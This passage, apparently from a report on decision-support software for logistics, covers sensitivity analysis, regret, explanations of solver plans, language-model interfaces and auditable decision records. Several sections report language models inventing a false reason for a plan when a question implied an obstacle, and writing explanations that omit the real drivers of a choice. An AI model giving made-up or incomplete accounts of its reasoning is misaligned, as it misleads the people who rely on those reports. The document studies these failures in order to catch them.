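An extra 300 kg of capacity adds no value, because it doesn't make room for another pallet. An extra 400 kg lets the crew add a pallet of blankets, which raises the value by 4. A commander who read "0.75 per hundred kilograms" and fought for an extra 300 kg would therefore gain nothing by getting it. Losing 100 kg lowers the value by 1.

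Supply plans are full of things that can't be split, such as trucks, flights, crews and refrigerated containers. Software should therefore solve the problem again with the limit changed by an amount someone could really obtain, and report the smallest change that would make a difference, which in this case is "400 kg more would allow one more pallet". It shouldn't display a shadow price calculated as if everything could be split.

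### Changing one thing at a time

A plan with twenty uncertain inputs has too many break-even values to work out by hand. Analysts commonly start from their best estimates and move one input at a time to its lowest and highest plausible values, holding the rest fixed. They often show the results in a tornado plot, a bar chart with one bar for each input. The chart is easy to read, and any change in the result must come from the input that moved.

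But this method can miss the effect of combined changes. Suppose the convoy's chance lies between 0.74 and 0.94 and the aircraft's between 0.94 and 1. Lowering only the convoy's chance to 0.74 gives 296 units for the convoy and 294 for the aircraft. Raising only the aircraft's chance to 1 gives 360 for the convoy and 300 for the aircraft. The analyst could report that the convoy comes out ahead in every test, but if both changes happen together, the aircraft leads by 300 to 296.

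The method fails more seriously when one part of a plan is a backup for another. Suppose the convoy can cross the river by the bridge or a ford. If either closes, the trucks use the other. Changing one thing at a time would make each crossing seem unimportant, but nothing arrives if both close. This is an *interaction*, where the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

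Andrea Saltelli, who helped to design the sensitivity auditing checklist, has long campaigned against changing one input at a time. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) use geometry to show how little this method explores. With three uncertain inputs, the possible combinations form a cube, with the best estimates at its centre. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within a ball that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of its volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only a quarter of one per cent of the volume, so the method leaves nearly all the combinations unexplored. The argument first appeared in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*.

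That percentage slightly overstates the practical problem, because many of the corners are very unlikely combinations. But in logistics, bad conditions tend to occur together. A flood that closes the bridge probably also closes the ford, raises the hospital's demand for blood and delays the reports of all this.

The habit is common even in highly cited research. Saltelli and colleagues searched papers published between 2012 and 2017, chose the most cited in each of 19 fields, and kept 280 for analysis. They concluded that 42 per cent of these failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly. The sample covers only scientific papers, so it can't show how suppliers of planning software test their tools, but it does suggest that buyers should ask what kind of sensitivity analysis they have been given.

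Changing one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, meaning that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Fewer than one in ten of the reviewed papers had a clearly linear model. Even with a linear model, the recommended plan can change at a combination of inputs that the analyst never tried, as the first example shows, because gradual changes in the scores can abruptly change which plan ranks first.

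Saltelli and colleagues also suggest why the practice persists. Moving many inputs at once makes a model more likely to crash, which is inconvenient for the modeller but helps a reviewer find programming errors. Honest testing may also produce a range of outcomes so wide that the client doesn't want to see it, and the modeller may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the result looks better. A planner who favours the convoy could test its chance only from 0.80 to 0.95 and truthfully report that the road was the better option at every value tested. The engineer responsible for the bridge should therefore set that range, and the risk owner should be able to see it.

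### Measuring many inputs together

*Global* methods vary all the inputs at once. The simplest draws thousands of random combinations from the plausible ranges, scores every plan for each, and counts how often each plan ranks first. If the convoy's chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.94, and the aircraft's anywhere from 0.94 to 1, the aircraft ranks first in about 11 per cent of combinations. This *uncertainty analysis* measures how uncertain the answer is. Finding which inputs cause the uncertainty takes a further step.

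The best-known way to do this uses *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. They divide up the variance of a result, which is a standard measure of how widely it spreads. If *Y* is the result and *X*ᵢ is one of the inputs, the first-order index is

*S*ᵢ = Var[E(*Y* | *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the first-order index, the analyst fixes one input, averages the result over all the others, and measures how much that average varies with the fixed input's value. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) interprets the index as the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if that input were known exactly. The *total index* also includes the effects of every interaction that involves the input.

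The two crossings show why both indices are useful. Suppose the bridge and the ford each have an independent 0.2 chance of being closed, and the convoy delivers its 400 units unless both are closed. Each crossing has a first-order index of 1/6, so the two separate effects account for only a third of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the rest. Each crossing's total index is therefore 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. An analyst who saw only the first-order indices might think neither crossing mattered much, and one who changed one crossing at a time would think neither mattered at all.

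An input with a large first-order index is worth measuring better. If an input's total index is close to zero, the designers can safely hold it at its best estimate and so leave it off the screen.

The main drawback is the amount of computing required. With *d* inputs there are 2^*d* − 1 indices if every interaction counts separately (*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, 2012). For twenty inputs that is more than a million, so analysts usually estimate only the first-order and total indices. Even these take a lot of computing. According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), estimating one input's index with an uncertainty of 10 per cent can take 10,000 runs of the model, though more evenly spread samples sometimes reduce this tenfold. If a theatre supply plan takes one minute to calculate, twenty inputs at 10,000 runs each would take 139 days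 on one computer. A tenfold saving would reduce that to two weeks, which is still too long for someone who has only ten minutes.

*Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (2016) covers fast approximations that reduce computing by standing in for a slow model. A reviewer then has to check the approximation too, especially near the point where the recommendation changes. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) describes measures based on the model's slope at many points. These generally need much less computing and put upper and lower bounds on the total index. They suit a plan's score better than the choice between plans, which has no slope because it stays the same until it suddenly flips. Running the model on many computers in parallel also shortens the wait. An agency could do the heavy analysis before the flood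 season and have the software recheck only the few inputs that turned out to matter.

The standard indices also assume that the inputs vary independently, and a flood that closes both crossings would violate that assumption. They measure how much each input contributes to the variance of a plan's score, but an input that contributes a lot may not affect which plan ranks higher. If uncertain demand changes the value of both loads by the same amount, it could account for most of the variance in each score without affecting the ranking. The analyst should therefore calculate the indices for the difference between the two plans' scores. With the ranges used above, the convoy's chance accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance in that difference, which is another reason to ring the roads office.

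### Plans that hold up in many futures

Planners often prefer to test whole scenarios, such as the loss of a port. The software can either keep the recommended plan and calculate how it would perform, or re-solve the problem to find the best plan for the new conditions. The screen should make clear which result it shows. If the bridge collapses, the convoy plan delivers nothing, while the re-solved plan uses the aircraft and has an expected delivery of 294 units. The second figure applies only if planners learn of the collapse before the convoy leaves. A tool that always re-solves will make operations look more adaptable than they are, because it assumes planners can reverse decisions they have already carried out.

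The gap between the two figures is called *regret*. In the notation of *Lecture 04* (2025), from a university course, which adapts earlier work by Robert Lempert and Myles Collins, the regret of plan *a* in future *x* is

*R*ₐ(*x*) = max *U*(*x*) − *U*ₐ(*x*)

where *U*ₐ(*x*) is that plan's expected result in that future and max *U*(*x*) is the best result that any available plan could achieve there. The table measures both in units of blood, for three invented futures.

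| Future | Convoy's chance | Aircraft's chance | Road: units | Aircraft: units | Regret of road | Regret of aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 0.90 | 0.98 | 360 | 294 | 0 | 66 |
| River rises further | 0.40 | 0.98 | 160 | 294 | 134 | 0 |
| Fog at the airfield | 0.90 | 0.50 | 360 | 150 | 0 | 210 |

One cautious rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The road's largest regret is 134 units and the aircraft's is 210, so the rule favours the road. The rule needs no probabilities for the three futures, which is useful when nobody can supply them, but its result depends heavily on which futures are listed. Without the fog, the aircraft's largest regret would be 66 and the rule would favour the aircraft. Whoever writes the list can therefore decide the result, so a reviewer needs to know who wrote it and what they left out.

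The recommendation also depends on which plans are compared. The constraints forbid sending 300 units by air and 100 by road, but that plan would deliver an expected 384, 334 and 240 units in the three futures. It would be the best plan in the first two and have a regret of 120 in the fog. If it were included, the largest regrets of the other plans would be 174 for the road and 210 for the aircraft, so splitting the load would have the smallest maximum regret.

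*Robust decision making*, another RAND method, applies this idea on a large scale. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) summarise it in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. Analysts test each plan against very many plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it misses its goals. Planners then change the plan to cope with those conditions, or accept them. The method builds on assumption-based planning, but a computer does much of the search for assumptions that could break the plan. For the blood delivery, the search would find the line *p* = 0.75*q*, below which the convoy is no longer the better choice.

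RAND has applied the method to military supplies. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested ways of choosing a stock of munitions when future threats and budgets were both uncertain, and found one strategy that held up over a wide range of futures. RAND presents the work as a proof of concept, so it shows that the calculation is feasible, but not that forces supplied this way do better. An earlier RAND study, *Global Combat Support Basing* (McGarvey, Tripp and colleagues, 2010), looked for ways to store the US Air Force's war reserves that would cost less overall and cope better with losing access to a storage site.

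Another way to make a plan robust is to delay part of it. Walton College's *Contested Postponement*, an article on army supply from a US business school, recommends holding some stock in a mobile pool and assigning it to forward sites only when planners know which unit needs what, so that the stock stays useful in more possible futures. Waiting also gives planners more information, as the road survey does, but supplies then take longer to arrive, and a hospital with four hours of blood left can't wait. The article accepts that some items have to be in place early.

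Some newer software includes the risk of a bad outcome in the score. *TRUST-ESD*, by Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), describes a business planning system that subtracts penalties for uncertainty and heavy losses from each plan's predicted value. It measures heavy losses by *conditional value at risk*, the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, the convoy delivers nothing and the aircraft delivers an average of 180 units, so a large enough penalty would reverse the recommendation. The size of the penalty is also a preference, so someone should be responsible for it and the screen should show it.

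Qiu and colleagues tested their system on retail sales data. Its average value was about 2 per cent lower than that of a version optimised for value alone, and its exposure to risk was 23 per cent lower than that of a strong rival method. They ran the tests themselves, using measures close to the ones the system tries to improve. Running out of stock in a shop is also a mild failure. The system draws its bad scenarios from within its own predicted range of results, so its worst case leaves out an event such as a bridge collapse if that range doesn't allow for it.

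### Pfaff's objection

C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, doubts that tests of this general kind can justify trust in a plan. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) accepts that the data's origin, the model's validation and its robustness are good grounds for trusting a system that describes the present, including one used in logistics. A person can check such a description, for example by counting the fuel. But he argues that these measures are "least helpful" when a system produces plans or predictions, because nobody can know in advance whether they are true.

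The outcome also may not show whether a recommendation was sound, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data can succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between *puzzles*, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and *mysteries*, which don't. Enemy intentions are a mystery in this sense. In the longer *Fighting with Data* (2026), he adds that relevant new information can even widen the range of reasonable probabilities, as might happen if a second engineer contradicted the first.

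In one of Pfaff's examples, from the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War, General Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines behind and marched between two enemy forces. This went against the accepted principles of the time, but Vicksburg fell. Pfaff allows that the move may have been a gamble made under political pressure. He also notes that neither Grant nor his subordinate Sherman, who did not see the same possibilities, had an independent way to estimate its chance of success.

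Stress tests answer part of this objection. They show what would have to be true for another plan to be better, without trying to establish that either plan will work. Nobody can verify tonight that the convoy will arrive, but anyone can check that it is the better choice if its chance of arriving is above 0.735, because that threshold follows from the loads, the goal and the aircraft's estimated chance. An engineer can answer part of the remaining question about the road by inspecting the bridge.

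They also help after a failure. If the convoy is lost, investigators can ask whether the evidence available that night supported a figure above 0.735, without having to argue about whether 0.90 was the true probability. This addresses Pfaff's example of the failed plan that was still the best choice.

The answer is much less useful when the danger is an enemy. If the threat to the convoy is an ambush, the break-even value is still 0.735, but no inspection can show whether the true probability is above or below it. The probability also depends on the plan itself, because the enemy may predict the recommended route. A test that varies the risk of ambush as if it were the weather will miss this. A stress test could have calculated how long Grant's army could last without its supply lines, but it could not have predicted what the Confederate generals would do. At best, the test shows the commander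 that his choice depends on his judgement of what the enemy will do.

A test also covers only what its designers put in the model. A plan that works in 10,000 simulated futures may fail in one that nobody imagined, and the large number can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Pfaff proposes to judge the whole combination of people, software and procedures by how well it fits its surroundings. His measures include how clearly the system shows the limits of its knowledge, whether a conclusion is strong enough to meet the commander's threshold for acting, and how well the system reconsiders alternatives as new information arrives. These are sensible aims, but he concedes that the threshold may be subjective and that people can fully assess a decision's quality only after carrying it out. His measures are therefore subject to the difficulty he identifies. They also seem to need stress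 tests, because comparing the evidence with a threshold for acting is very close to comparing an estimate with its break-even value. His objection is best taken as a warning against treating a good test result as proof that a plan will succeed.

### What belongs on one page

The risk owner doesn't need to see most of these calculations in full. For the blood delivery, the results that might affect the decision could fit on one page.

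| Item | What the page shows |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and goal | Road, for the highest average delivery |
| Best alternative | Aircraft, with 294 expected units against 360 |
| Chance that nothing arrives | Road 10%, aircraft 2% |
| What would reverse the advice | Convoy's chance below 0.735 (estimate: 0.90), or a goal of at least 250 units |
| Weakest evidence | Bridge last inspected six days ago, before the flood |
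| Most useful check | Road survey before departure, worth up to 29 units |
| Limit worth questioning | No split loads; without this rule, 384 expected units |
| Worst future tested | River rises further: road 160 units, aircraft 294 |
| Not tested | A storm that hits both the road and the airfield |

The middle rows are ordered so that the risk owner learns first what would reverse the advice, then how weak the evidence on that point is, and then what they could do about it in the time left. A tornado plot of twenty inputs would contain some of the same information, but the risk owner would have to search for it.

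The page should be shorter when the decision is easy. If an engineer had inspected the bridge an hour ago and no plausible change in the inputs or the goal favoured the aircraft, one line could replace most of the table, as long as the risk owner could open the ranges behind it. Software can fill in every row except the last from its own calculations. The last row will be different every night and has to be written by someone who knows the roads, the weather and the hospital.

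## Explaining why one plan was chosen over another

The one-page summary shows the best alternative the software found, but people often have a different one in mind. A nurse at the flooded hospital may want to know why the relief flight carries no blankets. A *contrastive explanation* answers that kind of question by showing why the software chose its plan over a named alternative. SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for explaining machine learning, don't provide this kind of explanation.

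### Scores that explain a forecast

SHAP and LIME score how much each input contributed to a single output of a trained model. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the case in question and takes the scores from that formula. SHAP divides the difference between the model's average output and the present output among the inputs. Suppose the road model gives convoys an average chance of 0.80 and gives tonight's convoy 0.90. SHAP might assign +0.12 to the bridge report, +0.03 to light traffic and −0.05 to the rain, which add up to the difference of 0.10.

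With these scores, a reviewer would see that the forecast relies heavily on a six-day-old bridge report. But the scores describe the model, and the road may behave differently. D'Elia, Termine and Flammini (2025), in *Towards explainable decision support using hybrid neural models for logistic terminal automation*, warn that such scores can mislead when inputs are correlated or interact, and that they may not reflect true causes. Rain and river level usually rise together, so a model can make good forecasts from the rain alone. A low score for the river level would then be no evidence that the river can't stop the convoy.

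Perfect SHAP scores would explain why the convoy's chance is 0.90, but they wouldn't justify sending it, because the choice also depends on the aircraft, the goal and the rule against splitting the load. That rule excludes the plan with the highest expected delivery, 384 units. SHAP would assign the rule a score of zero, because SHAP explains differences between outputs and the rule is the same every night.

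### Asking for a pallet of blankets

Software can explain a plan by solving the problem again with the user's alternative imposed. The relief flight in the earlier example carries whole pallets, and its best load is four pallets of fluids and no blankets, with a value of 20. To answer the nurse, the software adds the constraint *y* ≥ 1, where *y* is the number of pallets of blankets, and changes nothing else. The optimiser then returns three pallets of fluids and one of blankets, with a value of 19. So a pallet of blankets would displace a pallet of fluids and lower the value of the load by 1.

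The software can repeat this for larger requests.

| Pallets of blankets required | Best load | Value | What stops the crew adding another pallet of fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 fluids | 20 | Weight |
| At least 1 | 3 fluids, 1 blankets | 19 | Weight |
| At least 2 | 2 fluids, 2 blankets | 18 | Weight and floor space |
| At least 3 | 3 blankets | 12 | Floor space |

The first two pallets of blankets would each lower the plan's total value by 1, and the third would lower it by 6. A risk owner who hears that patients are lying in wet bedding might readily accept a loss of 1 or 2, especially since the values of 5 for fluids and 4 for blankets are someone's estimates. The table shows what the blankets would displace but doesn't settle whether to send them.

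Sometimes no permitted plan includes the alternative someone asks about. If the blood-bank manager asks why the blood isn't going partly by road and partly by air, the solver will find no plan that splits the shipment this way, because the constraints forbid it. Telling the manager that the split is impossible is a poor answer unless the software also identifies the constraint responsible.

### Finding the limits responsible

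*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called LLMxMIP that looks for those rules directly. It adds two constraints: the plan must include the user's alternative, and it must score at least as well as the original. Unless the alternative is equally good, no plan can satisfy all the constraints. The solver then finds an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*, a set of conflicting constraints in which removing any one constraint resolves the conflict.

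For the nurse's question, the set contains four constraints: at least one pallet of blankets, a value of at least 20, the weight limit and the floor limit. Without the weight limit, the crew could load four pallets of fluids and one of blankets. Without the floor limit, it could load six pallets of blankets, with a total value of 24. So both limits are part of the reason. Someone who saw only the re-solved load of three pallets of fluids and one of blankets, which leaves a floor space empty, might think floor space didn't matter.

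The answer also depends on how the software translates the question into a constraint. If the constraint is *exactly* one pallet of blankets, the floor limit is no longer in the set, because weight alone then rules out the fourth pallet of fluids. The screen should therefore show the constraint that the software added.

If the set of conflicting requirements includes the required score, the alternative is allowed but worse than the recommendation. If it doesn't, the alternative breaks the rules whatever its score. If there is no conflict, the alternative is as good as the recommendation, and the risk owner can choose it without accepting a worse score. A problem may contain several such sets, though, so a planner who gets one limit lifted may run into another.

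The method is fast enough for a risk owner who has ten minutes. In tests on 1,440 scheduling problems, each with 30 to 90 activities, the median time to find the conflict was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem. More than three-quarters of the searches took less than a minute.

### The smallest change that would reverse the choice

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change in the data that would make the alternative best. The convoy's break-even value of 0.735 is a simple case in which only one number may change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) defines three versions, which give different answers for the blankets:

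- A *weak* explanation makes at least one of the best plans include what the user wants. Raising the value of a pallet of blankets from 4 to 5 does this, because four fluids, three fluids with one of blankets, and two of each all score 20.
- A *strong* explanation makes every best plan include it. Any value slightly above 5 is enough, since two of each is then the only best load.
- A *relative* explanation requires only that a plan with the wanted feature stay within a chosen margin of the original score. With a margin of 5 per cent, nothing has to change, because 19 is already close enough to 20.

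Under a weak explanation, the nurse could get her value for blankets accepted and the aircraft could still leave without any, because the solver can pick any of the tied loads. No value for blankets makes three of fluids and one of blankets the only best load. Anyone who wants that load has to require it as a rule or change something other than the value of blankets.

Even deciding which change is "smallest" takes judgement. Raising the weight limit by 400 kg, or 17 per cent, would put a pallet of blankets on board, and so would changing the blankets' assigned value by 25 per cent. But the weight limit may be there to keep the aircraft safe, whereas the blankets' value is an opinion. Somebody has to decide which figures the software may change and how to compare them.

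Loads that can't be split make the calculation much harder. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) treats it as two nested problems: one searches for changes to the data, and the other finds the best plan after each change. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) offers a faster approximate method. Its example is a district that would have received a new facility if its population were 10 per cent higher. Residents can't act on that directly, but they can check whether the planners' population figure is 10 per cent too low. An approximate method may miss a smaller change than the one it reports, which would make the original decision look more secure than it is.

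### Putting questions to a solver in plain language

Few nurses would phrase their question as a mathematical constraint such as *y* ≥ 1. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, a system built by Microsoft researchers that uses a language model to translate between planners and a solver. In the paper's example, a user at a coffee company asks what would happen if the company banned shipments from one supplier to one roastery. The language model writes a line of code that sets that quantity to zero, the solver finds the new best plan, and the language model puts the result into words. Microsoft deployed the system for planners who assign servers to its data centres. Before that, answering a single what-if question had taken more than three operators and an engineer on call.

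Two later systems extend the idea. *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents Explainable Operations Research, which handles questions that change the structure of the problem. Closing a warehouse, for example, removes its storage limit and its routes. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that uses ready-made functions for routine questions. For "why not" questions, it lets the language model write code, since users can propose any alternative.

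| Source | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, OptiGuide with GPT-4 | Sets of similar questions on five planning problems; a set passes only if every answer is right | 93% with ten worked examples of the same kind, 84% with examples of other kinds |
| Zhang and colleagues, with GPT-4-Turbo | 300 questions on 30 problems, with one worked example | 95%, against 69% for OptiGuide and 88% for GPT-4-Turbo alone |
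| Chen and colleagues, OptiChat with o3 | 172 questions on 24 planning models | 89% overall, 78% on "why not" questions |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each team wrote its own test. OptiGuide's score fell from 93 to 69 per cent when its rivals chose the questions, and on those questions it did worse than the language model alone. The models in the table are also old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

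The kinds of mistake matter more. About two-thirds of OptiChat's errors with o3 were logic errors, in which the model expressed the wrong alternative or changed the wrong part of the problem. Such errors can produce a fluent answer to a different question from the one the user asked. Li and colleagues also saw code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong. Ambiguous requests add to the problem. Moving a delivery "fifteen days earlier" could mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline.

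Engineers can prevent many of these errors by writing functions for common calculations in advance. When Chen and colleagues removed these functions from OptiChat, o3's accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94 per cent to zero. The model did slightly better without them on simpler what-if questions, so the functions matter most for calculations that need specialist knowledge.

Another approach gives the language model less to write. Gathani (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, tested 405 what-if questions on three language models. When the models built interactive screens directly, 17 to 45 per cent of the screens failed to work, and up to 77.5 per cent of those that worked misrepresented the goal of the question. Gathani instead has the model write a short formal specification, which ordinary software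 turns into a screen. *ORPilot* (2026) proposes a similar design for solvers, in which the language model would edit only the relevant part of a planning model that has already passed its checks. Both designs produce a short text that a reviewer could read before trusting the answer. For the nurse's question, "At least one pallet of blankets; nothing else changed" would be enough.

### Computed answers and written reasons

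The fall from 20 to 19 is an explanation that anyone with the same data can recompute. A language model might add that fluids take priority in a flood, even though the calculation used only the numbers 5 and 4.

An explanation can easily mix computed results with commentary. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an airline asks what happens if it limits the number of aircraft of two types. The solver finds that the cost rises from $200,000 to $215,000. The written explanation reports this, then rates the impact at about 8 out of 10 and suggests that the limits may reflect maintenance availability. The cost comes from the solver, but the model of the airline's fleet contains nothing about maintenance, and the rating has no obvious scale. Showing computed results and commentary separately on the screen would let the reader treat them differently.

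Written explanations can also leave out reasons that determined the answer. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain the conflicting constraints that the solver had found for questions about university degree plans and project schedules. They gave it the constraints either as a plain list or as a graph that linked constraints affecting the same decisions, then counted how many of the reasons appeared in the text.

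| Problem | Reasons mentioned, from a list | Reasons mentioned, from a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Degree plans | 64% | 84% |
| Project schedules | 69% | 85% |

The graph helped a lot, but the explanations still left out about one reason in six. In one case with eight reasons, the text written from the list mentioned only three. Omissions were rare when there were fewer than five reasons, so the nurse would probably get a full answer, but someone questioning a theatre supply plan might not. A risk owner can't challenge a limit that the explanation leaves out. The simplest remedy is to print the solver's full list under the prose. The explanations of degree plans were also hard to read, requiring about 21 years of education by a standard readability formula.

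Without the solver's findings, a language model may invent a reason. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked a model why a student's plan didn't put a programming course in the third semester. The model replied that moving the course there would break the prerequisites for other courses, when in fact the plan would have been just as good. The question had implied that there was an obstacle. A planner who asks "Why can't the aircraft leave at six?" implies the same, and could get a convincing reason even if nothing prevents the aircraft from leaving then.

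A reviewer has even less to go on when a language model chooses the plan itself, because there is no solver run to compare with its stated reasoning. The model may write a page of steps that omits what drove the choice. The reviewer can check for this by changing a detail and asking again. Suppose the model always chooses the first depot listed, but its explanations mention only road conditions. Reversing the list would expose the omission. But the reviewer has to think of that test, and finding no hidden influence from one detail doesn't rule out influence from others.

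### Recalculating the plan

A reviewer can check much of a plan without relying on its explanation. Ordinary code can add up the weight of a load, compare it with the aircraft's limit and confirm that each journey fits in the time available.

The value of such checks is clearest in a study of investment advice, a field with similarly exact rules about limits and costs. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, wrote a program that tests each recommendation against fixed rules, with no second AI model involved. For example, a broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order. A single $900 order costs one fee, and two $450 orders cost two, so the program rejects the split. (The logistics equivalent is sending two half-empty trucks where one would do.)

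They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 24 difficult cases, three times each under each set of instructions.

| What the model received | GPT-5.5, valid recommendations | Opus 4.8, valid recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 60% | 53% |
| The case and the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| The case and the fee arithmetic already done | 100% | 99% |

Doing the arithmetic for the models removed nearly every failure, while explaining the rules made almost no difference. GPT-5.5's invalid answers were all arithmetic errors, and Opus 4.8 often gave no amounts. Logistics software could similarly use ordinary code to calculate weights, fuel and journey times before passing the problem to a language model. It is unknown whether the improvement would be as large for a supply plan, which has many more interacting limits.

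The study also shows that resemblance to a trusted plan is a weak test of a new one. In a larger set of 120 cases, an artificial advisor designed to copy a reference portfolio matched it 94 per cent of the time, but only 58 per cent of its recommendations were valid. It picked the right investments but split the orders wrongly. A supply plan could similarly include the right depots and vehicles but still overload a truck.

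*ConstraintBench* (2026) takes plans that a language model writes directly, checks each constraint separately, and reports every violation. This is more useful to a planner than a verdict on the whole plan, because if only one truck is overloaded, someone may be able to fix it. But a plan can satisfy every constraint in a planning model that is wrong. If nobody entered a bridge's 20-tonne load limit, a plan that sends a 30-tonne truck over it will pass the check. *OptiRepair* (2026), which uses AI agents to repair faulty supply-chain models, therefore also tests whether the repaired model's results make sense for a supply chain.

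### Asking a second AI system

Fixed rules can't detect some problems, such as a plan that meets every numerical limit but contradicts a commander's written order, but a second AI system might. Scale AI will supply that system for Navigator's US Army contract. Gallatin AI describes the validation as "grounded in mission context", but its announcement includes no test results and doesn't specify what the second system will check.

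A validator adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 plans contain a serious error and that the validator catches 90 per cent of errors, whatever their cause. Only 10 faulty plans get through. Now suppose that half of the errors come from out-of-date road reports that both systems rely on. The validator misses all 50 of those and 5 of the rest, so 55 faulty plans get through, and the risk owner sees the same approval as in the first case.

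Two systems from different companies can still make the same errors because they may have learned from much of the same text or use the same map. The validator may also read the first system's explanation and repeat its reasoning. A buyer can reduce these risks by giving the validator a separate source, such as the river gauge, and by having it assess the plan before it receives the explanation. The buyer can also plant known faults in test plans and count how many the validator catches. The results should list each kind of fault separately, since a validator that finds every overloaded truck but misses every stale road report could still have a good average.

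### Rules that people can read but not work out

Software can also make a choice understandable by writing a readable rule for making it. *TRACE* (Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez, 2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to study a computer system's logs and write rules for assigning tasks to processors. The tests covered cloud computing and 5G networks, but the problem resembles assigning loads to trucks. In a simulated cloud with 50 servers, the system's best rule lost no tasks, while the best rule from each of four rival methods lost some.

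Three AI models from different companies then rated each method's best rule from 1 to 5 in a smaller, ten-server test.

| Question for the judges | TRACE | Rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Do the variables refer to real conditions in the system? | 3.33 | 1.00–1.27 |
| How quickly could an operator find and edit the part that deals with overload? | 4.67 | 1.33–2.00 |
| Could someone predict an assignment by hand? | 1.00 | 2.00–5.00 |

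The rule that scored 5.00 on the last question has three lines and assigns tasks by the remainder after a division. Anyone can work it out, but it doesn't account for how fast or busy a processor is, so an operator would have no basis for judging an assignment. TRACE's rule uses predicted processing times and overload, which an operator can judge, but the predictions come from a small statistical model, and nobody can work through the rule by hand.

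Ayala-Romero and colleagues call the scores "indicative" because the judges saw only one rule from each method. No human operators took part. One judge came from the same model family as the agent that had studied the logs, although all three ranked TRACE first on the first two questions. The second question covers only part of auditability, because checking a decision takes more than finding the right line of a rule. For example, a dispatcher could easily read a rule that sends each load on the truck with the shortest predicted journey unless that truck is full. But to confirm that the rule picked the right truck last night, the dispatcher would have to run the same prediction model on last night's data.

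## Keeping a record that can be checked and rerun

The decision record should include the data, the model and its settings, because a dispatcher can't repeat a prediction without all three. *Replay* means running the recorded calculation again to see whether it gives the same recommendation. It can reveal a recommendation that the recorded data don't support, but it often fails for innocent reasons, because the same software can give different answers on the same data.

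### What goes in the record

A record is sufficient if someone who wasn't there can work out what the software recommended and why, repeat the calculation, and see what the risk owner knew at the time. This invented record of the blood delivery would probably be sufficient.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and goal | Road convoy, for the highest average delivery, 14:05 |
| Data snapshot | 400 units in stock at 08:00; bridge "open", inspected six days ago; chances of arriving 0.90 (road) and 0.98 (aircraft) |
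| Versions | Road model 3.2, solver 11.0 |
| Settings | No split loads; no time limit; seed 0 |
| Assumptions | Bridge stands until the convoy has crossed; a load arrives in full or not at all |
| Alternatives and scores | Aircraft, 294 units against 360; split load, 384, but not permitted |
| Failed checks | Bridge inspection older than the 12-hour limit for floods |
| What the person saw | Saved image of the one-page summary, opened at 14:07 |
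| Response and reasons | Duty officer rejected the convoy at 14:14 and sent the aircraft: "Hospital needs 250. Nobody has checked the bridge since the flood." |
| Outcome | 300 units arrived at 16:20; hospital used 230; roads office closed the bridge at 19:30 |

Software can fill in most of the record automatically. The saved image of the screen is necessary because a check may fail without anyone noticing. If the warning about the bridge had appeared on a second page that the officer never opened, the data would be the same, but the officer would not have seen the warning.

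The officer has to record the reasons before anyone knows the outcome, and the outcome should go in later as a separate dated entry. Suppose the convoy would have crossed the bridge at 18:30, an hour before the bridge closed. It would probably have got through, and an officer who wrote up the decision the next morning might be tempted to add a better reason for rejecting the recommendation.

### Six questions for an auditor

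Ordinary software logs contain much less. They list events in order, such as a user signing in or a program finishing. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposed a software layer of the same name that takes a user's goal, lists ways to achieve it, removes those that break a policy, ranks the rest and stores a record of the choice. Chernov compared this record with a log from *admission control*, which checks one proposed change to a computer system against a set of rules and then admits or rejects it. Chernov asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each, without access to the system that made the decision.

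| Question | Brain API record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an alternative that obeyed the rules? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

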